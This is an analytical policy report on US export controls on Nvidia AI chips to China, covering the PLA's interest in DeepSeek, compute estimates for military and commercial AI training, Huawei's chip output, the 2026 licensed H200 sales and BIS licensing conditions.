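Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, argued in a January 28 letter to Lutnick that Nvidia's "extensive technical support" had enabled DeepSeek to reach the leading edge of AI, and that DeepSeek was "now integrated" into PLA systems. He relied on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia, according to Nellis (2026) in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. For the second claim, he cited the Jamestown Foundation's study of PLA purchasing documents, according to AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'*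 (2026).

The committee has strong evidence of the technical support because it came from Nvidia, which provided the support. It is harder to know how much the support mattered, since DeepSeek had capable engineers of its own and the documents can't show what it would have achieved without help. In its letter, the committee also accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer, which is different from accusing Nvidia of knowingly helping the PLA.

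There is good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated their use, against one for a model from Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick describe several others:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training ground for cyberwarfare that worked with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack".
- In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images.
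- Other requests were for software to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

These are still requests, whereas "now integrated" implies that the systems are in use. The public evidence of use is mostly promotional. For instance, when the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometers an hour, Communist Party officials publicized it as an example of what DeepSeek could do.

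Since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, evidence of military use doesn't by itself show that the company cooperated. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The spokesperson gave no evidence for this claim.

Nvidia replied to the committee that China's own chips were more than enough for its armed forces, "with millions to spare". It used nearly the same words about WireScreen's study four months later. The number is plausible, since the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026, according to The New York Times. But Nvidia was responding to the claim that the PLA needs its chips, not to the committee's complaint that the PLA had gained from a model Nvidia had helped to improve. Both Nvidia and the committee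 could be right, because a unit could run DeepSeek's model entirely on Huawei chips and still benefit from the American chips that trained it.

The committee's point would apply to nearly every Chinese model of that period. Of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China. So if the PLA adopted almost any of them, it was using a model trained on Western chips, even if it never bought any itself. Some developers may be moving away from Western chips. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, trains models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek seemed slower to switch. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model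 on smuggled Blackwell chips.

This indirect route is probably the larger one. A few dozen chips in a PLA laboratory are enough to run or adapt an existing model, but not to train a leading one from scratch. The PLA depends on companies with thousands of chips for that, and McFaul and Bresnick know of no Chinese government project with models as good as those companies' models.

### What the US government has said

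American officials often express more confidence about the PLA's demand for chips than the public evidence supports, and they give little indication of what else they are basing it on.

The Pentagon's late 2025 report on China's military supports the view that the PLA is counting on AI. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon assessed that China expects the next revolution in warfare to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing, which Chinese strategists call "intelligentized" warfare. A military with that plan would want a lot of computing power, but the assessment is about doctrine and would hold even if the PLA used only Huawei chips.

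The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a statement closer to Rudd's in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, 2026. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security risks of trade with China. According to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, the commission found that China was "seeking to evade U.S. export controls" to get the most advanced chips for its intelligentization drive. It also judged that China was well behind in computing power, largely because of the controls.

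Like Rudd, the commission attributed the effort to "China" in that sentence, and news reports attributed it to China's military. The commission had more reason than Rudd to expect this reading, since it explicitly tied the chips to a military program. However, it is not an intelligence agency, and the press reported its finding alongside familiar evidence. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, paired the finding with purchasing records from 2019 to 2025 in which PLA-linked buyers had sought Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. WireScreen covered the same years, and the Times mentions nuclear simulation among the uses in WireScreen's records.

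Some of the government's evidence may be secret. Two days after the commission's report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published an investigation of Chinese AI models. One annex covers Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and another is classified. In April, Rudd told Banks that he would rather discuss the PLA's use of AI in a closed session.

The public sources agree partly because they share material. The Wire China used WireScreen's database for its study of Nvidia's partners, Moolenaar's committee relied on Jamestown for information on the PLA's use of DeepSeek, and Jamestown, CSET and WireScreen all searched the PLA's own purchasing notices. Those notices are strong evidence of what PLA units wanted, because the units wrote them for suppliers and not for Americans. But none of the notices records a delivery, so even many studies of them can't confirm that the units received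 the chips.

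## What advanced AI chips add to weapons

Rudd told Warren that China wanted AI chips "to accelerate its development of AI-enhanced weapons." How much the chips would speed up that work depends on the task. A missile has room for one small chip. A single server can train a model to recognize ships, but training a large language model takes thousands of chips running for weeks. Export limits on data-center chips therefore slow some military projects much more than others.

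| Use | A Chinese example | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on board a drone or missile | An engine model for hypersonic vehicles, tested on an Nvidia Jetson module | A module that costs a few hundred dollars |
| Training a model to recognize targets | The Rocket Force University of Engineering's system for satellite and similar images | One data-center chip, or a few servers |
| Planning and decision support with a large language model | Xi'an Technological University's DeepSeek-based system | About eight data-center chips to run the model, thousands to train it |
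| Simulation for weapons design | Northwestern Polytechnical University's use of 24 A100s for structures and fluid flow | Anything from one server to a supercomputer |

### Small chips on board

A scramjet is an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound, and it can power a missile at more than five times the speed of sound. Its controller has to keep adjusting the fuel, but sensors measure only part of what happens inside the engine. A mathematical model can estimate the rest if the onboard computer runs it fast enough. In *One-dimensional modeling of scramjet based on GPU parallel acceleration* (2024), Wen, Su and colleagues from Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Institute tried this on a Jetson TX2i, a small Nvidia module for industrial machines.

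Their model divides the engine's length into as many as 500 slices and calculates the pressure, temperature and speed of the gas in each. They wanted an answer within 25 milliseconds. The module's ordinary processor took up to 1.4 seconds, which they cut to 162 milliseconds by improving the code. The module also has a small GPU, but it couldn't calculate the slices together because each calculation needed the result from the slice before it. The researchers instead used the neighboring slice's result from the previous step. The GPU could then calculate all 500 slices at once, and it finished in 13 to 24 milliseconds, with errors smaller than the sensor noise.

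The module has about a fiftieth of an H100's capability and was not subject to US export controls, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. On the scale US rules use for AI chips, it scores about 40, compared with 15,840 for the H200. A data-center chip would have been a worse choice because the host computer, large power supply and cooling system it needs weigh too much for a missile.

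Chen reported in the newspaper article that the team had installed the module in an aircraft that can fly at more than seven times the speed of sound, but Wen and colleagues describe only tests on a controller. They also write that they would have to model the air inlet and correct for shock waves before anyone could use the system in a hypersonic vehicle. Their model consists of physics equations and uses no AI. The study is good evidence that some military computing doesn't need a data-center chip, but the system it describes isn't an AI-enhanced weapon.

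A module like this can also run a small recognition model. If the model needs 10 billion operations for each picture and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, it would need 300 billion operations a second, about a quarter of the TX2i's maximum. The PLA is interested in such uses. Reuters saw two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help.

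Outsiders rarely know which chips a Chinese weapon carries. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2026), a US Air Force research center, found little public information about the guidance technology of China's hypersonic weapons and warned that state media might exaggerate how well the weapons work.

### Training a model to recognize targets

A drone's small chip usually runs a model that engineers trained on larger chips. They train it by showing it labeled pictures, measuring its mistakes and adjusting its parameters, many millions of times.

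Project Maven began in 2017 with models that identified objects in drone video, and the Pentagon had to buy large numbers of GPUs for it. That November, its director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, told an Nvidia conference that the Pentagon "should not buy another weapons system without AI", according to Allen's essay for CSIS.

Maven needed GPUs to run its models as well as to train them, because a military with many cameras has a lot of video to search. For example, if a larger recognition model needs 250 billion operations per frame, an H200 running at 40% of its maximum speed could process about 50 live feeds at 30 frames a second. A force with 5,000 cameras would need about 100 of these chips, and one chip would take about two years to search a million hours of archived video. Nvidia's best chip in 2017 was roughly an eighth as fast, so Maven would have needed many more.

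The best-documented Chinese case is the patent application from the Rocket Force University of Engineering, whose researchers trained a target-detection model on A100s. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA has also asked companies for similar tools, including software to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, to find camouflaged people, and to recognize submarines by their sound and help guide torpedoes to them.

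Most of the requests in the study had fairly small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was mostly buying experiments. The study found no requests for major weapons systems and could not establish whether the PLA had adopted anything the experiments produced.

### Language models for planning

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA wants software that helps commanders make decisions in part because it doesn't fully trust its own officers' judgment. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

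Xi'an Technological University claims that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, against 48 hours for human planners. The human figure allows about 17 seconds for each scenario, which is not how people plan battles. The system would have to assess more than 200 scenarios a second. If DeepSeek wrote just 100 words about each, it would produce more than 20,000 words a second, which is a lot for a small server. An ordinary simulation probably did most of the assessment, with the language model setting it up or summarizing the results.

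Some Chinese military researchers think DeepSeek reduces the PLA's need for powerful chips. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, they credit it with bringing advanced reasoning to Huawei's weaker processors. One paper from the National University of Defense Technology claims that DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than systems of GPT-4's class. This figure can't come from a direct comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published how much energy GPT-4's training took.

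Other researchers claim that DeepSeek is small enough for drones, but experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider its reasoning model, R1, too large for small unmanned vehicles. They prefer V3, which they describe as more compact. In fact, the two are the same size, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. The experts may have been thinking of the much smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1. A drone could carry one of those, but the smaller model would reason less well than R1.

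### How much computing the training takes

The illustrative calculation below assumes that an H200 can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

- A recognition model that needs 10^20 operations takes one chip 250,000 seconds, or about three days.
- A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, takes 10,000 chips 825,000 seconds, or about ten days.

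These inputs are reasonable. The H200's listed speed on 16-bit numbers is almost exactly 10^15 operations per second. Engineers usually estimate a language model's training computation by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters in use and the number of word fragments in the training text. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It also reported that the main training run took about 2.7 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That is about 35% of the chips' 16-bit speed, so the assumed 40% is slightly generous.

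The figure for the recognition model is a rough guess, probably high for a simple system. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, takes only about 3 × 10^18 operations to train on 1.28 million images. The higher figure allows for a bigger network and sharper images.

Newer language models take far more computation to train than V3 did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 150 times as many as V3. If the largest training runs have kept growing at the rate McGuire gives, by a factor of 4.2 a year, the largest at the end of 2026 would take roughly a thousand times as many as V3.

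| Chips | Recognition model | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H200 | 3 days | 260 years | 40,000 years |
| 16 H100s, the number a PLA laboratory requested | 4 hours | 16 years | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 H200s, about what several Chinese internet firms each obtained | under a minute, in theory | 10 days | 4 years |
| 150,000 H200s, the most that Tencent could buy if all its approved chips were H200s | seconds, in theory | 15 hours | 3 months |

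The table overstates the performance of large clusters, because chips lose more time to exchanging results as their number grows, but the differences are so large that this hardly matters.

If China could get only H20s, training the recognition model on one chip would take about three weeks instead of three days. That delay would matter little to a weapons program that lasts for years. The V3-sized run would take about two months on 10,000 chips, which would also be acceptable to a company, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 26 years on the same number of chips.

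Limits on bulk sales therefore affect large models far more than simple recognition. A military laboratory needs only a server or two for recognition, which it could get from a smuggler, old stock or Huawei.

The value of the limits then depends on how much larger models improve weapons. Leading American developers are betting that superior hardware will bring transformative abilities, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). That bet is about AI in general, and a model 150 times as expensive may not be much better at guiding a missile. Among military uses, larger models would probably help most with hacking. Mythos, the Anthropic model that Slotkin asked Rudd about, is a general-purpose model, not a specialized hacking tool.

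### Simulation for weapons design

Weapons designers use simulation to test a shape or material before they build it. Iain Boyd, who directs a national security center at the University of Colorado, told Domino Theory that faster computers give designers "a more accurate design, achieved in less time and at a reduced cost". American worries about this predate AI chips. In 1997, after reports that China had used American supercomputers to design a fighter jet, Congress barred exports of advanced supercomputers to China.

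These simulations can be much larger than the scramjet team's, which used 500 slices. Wen and colleagues cite studies of high-speed flow and combustion that divided the space into more than a million cells and used powerful graphics cards, including the V100, an older Nvidia data-center chip. Allen's CSIS essay cites a Wall Street Journal review that found China's top nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought American GPUs.

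The H200 is better for this work than its official score suggests. Physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Nvidia rates the H200 at 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second and the H20 at 1 trillion. The newer B300 manages only a little over 1 trillion, because Nvidia designed it for the short numbers that AI uses. So the argument that the H200 is too old to matter is at its weakest for weapons simulation. (The advantage shrinks or disappears when a program spends most of its time fetching data, because memory speed then matters more.)

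China can already simulate weapons without the H200. In 2016 it unveiled what was then the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors. The United States designed its nuclear arsenal on much weaker machines. In 1993, the year after the last US nuclear test, the world's fastest computer was at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and did about 60 billion 64-bit operations a second. A single H200 can do more than 500 times as many. American designers also had the results of real explosions, which simulation now partly replaces. More H200s would let Chinese designers improve their simulations by trying more variations in greater detail.

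Most of this work doesn't use AI, so a missile it produced would not be "AI-enhanced" in Rudd's sense. BIS still gave weapons simulation as a reason for the 2022 controls. AI is starting to play a part, however. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* describes a Chinese system that learns to analyze wind-tunnel experiments. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a senior engineer who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. He praised its potential for aeronautical research, but that doesn't show that it has improved an aircraft.

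### Obstacles other than chips

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train weapons on. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) analyzed 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics discuss this and other problems. Exercises are less intense than combat, so a system that learned from them might behave differently in a war. Data from real battles would also be hard to label, because the enemy tries to deceive. Authors at a naval academy also complained that some military data was still on paper.

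Testing is difficult too, since nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacked common standards for judging the results. An enemy could tamper with the training data or break into the network. Drones often can't send their video to a data center in real time, so the PLA has a reason to put more computing on board. Many of the authors also doubted that soldiers could trust systems whose decisions nobody can explain. They worried about attacks on civilians or their own side, and about machines that start or escalate a war.

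Faster chips would do little to solve most of these problems. However, the articles probably understate the importance of chips, because most of them appeared while Chinese institutions could still buy A100s, before the US restricted sales in October 2022. The authors may not have known about secret projects or felt free to criticize the PLA. Bresnick also notes that the American military faces many of the same problems, so they don't necessarily put China behind.

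Some of the doubts remained after DeepSeek arrived. Chinese military researchers reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Defense institutes found that response times varied and that tests had used too few cases to be reliable. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* describes further doubts about whether the PLA has enough skilled staff and whether its centralized command would let officers make good use of advice from AI.

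More computing power can make up for some of the missing combat data. Chinese authors suggest training weapons on simulated battles, or taking a model trained on a similar task and adapting it with a small number of military examples. They also warn that simulations are slow and expensive.

A model that recognizes American destroyers has to learn from pictures of ships, but a general-purpose language model like DeepSeek can translate a captured document without special military training, because it learned languages from ordinary text. The PLA's lack of combat data hardly matters for jobs like this. The PLA still needs a good general model, which a developer has to train on thousands of chips, and enough chips of its own to run it. This is why McFaul and Bresnick expect limits on China's commercial AI developers to slow the PLA as well.

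This could be true even if the Chinese researchers are right to praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power. If each answer takes less computing power, the PLA can use the model for more jobs, and its total demand for chips may rise. The Jamestown Foundation found that DeepSeek-related tenders became more frequent during 2025, which fits this explanation. But there are no public figures for the PLA's total use of computing power, so outsiders can't check whether it has risen.

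The Institute for the Study of War judges in its *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* that US export controls have constrained China's AI development. McFaul, who supports the controls, is less hopeful about how much they can constrain China's military. The wide range of AI technologies the PLA wants, he said in a remark published by CSET, "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization." Many of these technologies, such as sonar recognition, need so few chips that a limit on bulk sales would hardly delay them.

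## Whether China still wants American chips, and whether it needs them

In early November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. The US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese companies, and internet companies there wanted it, but the Chinese government wouldn't allow large shipments to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nine months earlier Rudd had written that China was "aggressively seeking" advanced AI chips.

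Rudd treated China as a single buyer, but the central government mostly wants China to make its own chips, while Chinese internet companies want very large numbers of Nvidia's. The PLA asks for small numbers of both.

### The Chinese government's position

The Chinese government has objected to the US controls since they began in October 2022, when its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and protect American dominance in technology. China had also attached conditions when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. In September 2025 its antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by offering Chinese customers weakened chips, although US rules required this, according to Nvidia (2026). The finding implies that Chinese customers deserved the better chips,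 which is hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to stop them buying any.

The Chinese government also says it worries about security. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden features that could track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did, and linked the accusation to American bills that would require such features. The accusation suited a government that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but the worry has some basis. The Chip Security Act, an American bill meant to curb smuggling, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which gives China another reason to distrust the chips it can buy legally.

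Self-reliance probably matters most to the Chinese government. Nvidia told investors that the government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-center chips. An official action plan also endorsed new efficiency standards for data centers, based on how much computing a chip does for each watt of power and each unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would do badly under these standards because it has reduced processing power and fast memory. According to Technopolis News, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the government would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

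China's public statements on military AI call for restraint. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it urged countries to develop the technology prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage" through it. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

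None of these statements contradicts Rudd, because a government can promise to keep a person in charge of a weapon and still want better chips to develop it.

### The licensed H200 sales of 2026

BIS granted the first H200 licenses in February, and by May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But each purchase also needed permission from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which relayed a Financial Times report. The Chinese review was stricter than the American one. Kessler, who runs BIS, even pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

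On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). That month the Chinese government seemed to loosen its position. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, though total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. They wanted the companies to favor Chinese chips for inference.

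The distinction makes sense for a country trying to replace Nvidia. Slow links or unreliable software can hold up a whole training run, whereas inference divides more easily among separate machines. Inference also creates steady demand as more people use AI, so reserving it for Chinese chips gives Huawei and its rivals a large protected market.

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, and by November several large internet companies had about that many. The Financial Times reported that their American licenses covered up to 100,000 chips each. The Chinese government wanted them to keep most of those chips off the mainland and directed them toward Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many.

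Nvidia reported that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26. In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, they rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of the company's $107.6 billion in revenue.

If Nvidia charged about $27,000 per chip, which is only an assumption, the $2.4 billion in revenue would cover around 89,000 chips. That would mean either that eight or nine companies received 10,000 each or that the revenue included some chips that never left Hong Kong. At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion, so Nvidia can't have sold most of them. It had built the chips largely for Chinese customers, and in the first half of its financial year it took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and orders.

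### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress gave no reason when she announced the halt on November 17. She also left the chips out of Nvidia's sales forecast, but that means little by itself. In August Nvidia had forecast no data-center computing revenue from China for the next quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there.

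China's import limits could have stopped shipments without any decision by Nvidia. If the planning agency had let several companies buy 10,000 chips each and then approved no more, shipments would have ended once Nvidia filled those orders. But the limits had been in place all year, so they don't explain the timing of Nvidia's announcement.

The new US rule of November 16 fits the date better, but it deals with advanced American chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers over a network, whereas Nvidia was selling H200s under license to buyers in China. Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid more trouble in Washington so soon after Huang's resignation.

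Technopolis News describes Nvidia as choosing to leave the Chinese market, which may be right but goes further than what Kress said. A shortage of factory capacity is a less likely reason for the halt, because hundreds of thousands of H200s already existed. Whatever the cause, the halt is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies wanted the chips.

### What the internet companies want

The companies' own spending is the best evidence that they do. AsiaOne reported that at the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These figures come from one unnamed person, and a rise in memory prices in 2026 probably accounts for part of the increase.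 Still, buyers don't usually pay three times as much for an aging chip if they can easily get one as good.

The resellers' high price probably came from buyers who had no legal way to get an H200. Nvidia could sell only to companies with permission from both governments, while the resellers could sell to anyone willing to take the risk. Nvidia said in August that it hadn't been able to pass any of the 25% US tariff on to its Chinese customers, which would be surprising if those customers were desperate.

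ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which both governments allow and which are weak enough to export without a license. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 25. The order may not be delivered in full, and the companies may have negotiated a discount, but its size makes it hard to believe that Chinese companies have lost interest in Nvidia.

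James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued in August that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese chips were taking over the market. But Chinese chipmakers could well have most of the market even if customers still prefer Nvidia, because China's government has kept out most of Nvidia's data-center chips. Their market share would then be better evidence that the policy worked than that their chips are good.

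### How much China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to make millions in 2026. Part of the difference is real growth between the two years. The estimates also matter politically, because a higher one strengthens the case for selling American chips to China rather than withholding them.

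A count of chips also doesn't measure their quality. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, does about 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to specifications Huawei announced in September 2025. It scores about 8,000 on the scale US rules use, against 15,840 for the H200. The first version's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's rate. McGuire, who supports the controls, forecast in late 2025 that even if Huawei greatly increased production, it would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

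If Huawei makes 2 million Ascend 950s in a year, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would match the processing performance of about 1.2 million of them, or more than half a year's production. The Chinese government would be giving that up by holding back the H200s. It either thinks the shortage is bearable or is willing to accept a large loss for the sake of independence. In either case, it does not appear to be aggressively seeking American chips.

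*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei's much smaller chip output and the lower energy efficiency of its best chips. The comparison doesn't depend on production forecasts, but two sites can't represent two countries, since China could spread its chips over more places. The size of a country's biggest sites still matters for the largest training runs, which need a great many chips working together.

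Huawei's chips are already good enough for inference. DeepSeek reported that Ascend 950s handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That fits the government's plan to run models on Chinese chips, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek can train its best models on them. In July, Chinese officials told companies including DeepSeek that they could buy H200s for training.

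### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models aren't much worse than American ones, though they would be if computing power decided everything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (closed models are ones whose developers don't let anyone download them). American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably wider.

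This is weaker evidence than it looks for supporters of chip sales, who can take it as a sign that the controls have failed or that chips matter less than opponents of the sales think. Chinese developers haven't relied on Chinese chips alone. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, which the developers may have smuggled in or rented abroad.

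Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, which saves them some of the computation and research the originals needed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several reasons. The three-month gap therefore shows how well Chinese companies do with all the American technology they can get, and they would probably fall further behind without it.

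### Whether the armed forces are short of chips

The PLA may still get enough chips during a national shortage. Outsiders don't know whether Huawei supplies the military before its commercial customers, but a government that decides which companies may import H200s could easily arrange it. The PLA's known orders are also small. The largest in WireScreen's records, the cluster of at most about 3,800 AI chips, would take about 0.2% of 2 million.

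The PLA could therefore get enough Chinese chips to recognize targets, adapt existing models or run them in a headquarters, even while Alibaba and Tencent did not have enough. Nvidia said that China's own chips were more than enough for the country's armed forces, and it was probably right about these uses.

The PLA has nonetheless kept asking for Nvidia chips by name. Its researchers may know Nvidia's software and have programs that would take months to rewrite, or a small laboratory may find it easier to order Nvidia chips from a local reseller than to wait for an allocation of Huawei's. In either case, the laboratory would lose time without Nvidia chips but could do most of its work on Huawei's.

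Training a large model is different. The table shows how many Ascend 950s the PLA would need to finish a training run in three months. It assumes that each chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones and achieves 40% of its 16-bit speed in practice, or 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The 40% figure is generous to Huawei, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and very large clusters waste more time.

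| Training run | Operations | Ascend 950s needed for three months | Share of 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 2,100 | 0.1% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 320,000 | 16% |
| The largest run at the end of 2026, if past growth continued | 3.3 × 10^27 | about 2.1 million | 105% |

If the PLA had priority for Huawei's chips, it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 while hardly affecting other customers' supply. Training one like Grok 4 would take about a sixth of Huawei's annual output, and the largest training run would need more chips than Huawei made all year. Most of those chips would otherwise go to the companies whose models the PLA already uses. Priority over civilian customers therefore solves the PLA's direct shortage without easing the national one, and the PLA still depends on the whole country's chip supply for the most advanced models.

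Whether that matters for weapons depends on how much the PLA loses by using a model a few months old. A delay of a few months would hardly affect a target-recognition system that takes years to test and issue to troops. It could matter more in hacking, where an attacker with a better model may find a flaw before the defender fixes it. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity, about twice the general gap Raschka found.

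## Whether export rules can keep the chips from China's military

Opponents of the H200 sales want a ban, and supporters want licenses with conditions. Either policy works only if officials can find out where the chips go and who uses them. This is hard because China's military asks for so few chips. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, which a smuggler can carry in a van. The servers can also stay in Malaysia while a laboratory in China rents them.

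### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

An exporter that wants case-by-case review must give BIS the nine certifications listed in the Federal Register (2026). If it neither supplies them nor promises to supply them before shipping, BIS returns to a presumption of denial. The table groups the main requirements by subject.

| Subject | What the exporter must do | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
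| Testing | Have an independent American laboratory confirm the performance of each shipment | United States |
| Volume | Show that exports to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip | Company sales records |
| American supply | Show that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users | Order books and factory contracts |
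| Buyer checks | Describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers, and list intended remote users from China and seven other countries | Mostly China |
| Military use | Confirm that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that barred parties won't get remote access | China |

BIS can use American laboratories and company records to check compliance with the testing, volume and supply conditions. But those conditions do little to keep chips from the PLA, and the conditions that might do more concern what happens in China.

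The laboratory test guards against an exporter who ships a faster chip than the license allows. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and it may test a sample it chooses from each batch. It has no role after the chips are shipped.

The volume limit is based on all the chips of a model that American customers have received since it went on sale. For BIS to approve 879,868 chips under this limit, American customers must have received about 1.76 million of the same models. The limit will almost stop rising as they move to newer chips. The limit restrains China's total computing power, but a thousandth of those 879,868 chips would be about 880, or 55 times the 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025. The supply condition allows for "normal lead times", which is about as vague as the "commercially standard" delivery times in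 the GAIN AI Act.

Under the military condition, the exporter has to confirm that barred users won't get access to the chips, "even remotely or after the sale", according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Barred users include military users and companies on the Entity List. Nvidia therefore has to vouch for the future behavior of Tencent's customers, whom it probably doesn't know. The rule doesn't include the Pentagon's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, which helps explain how BIS could approve sales to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

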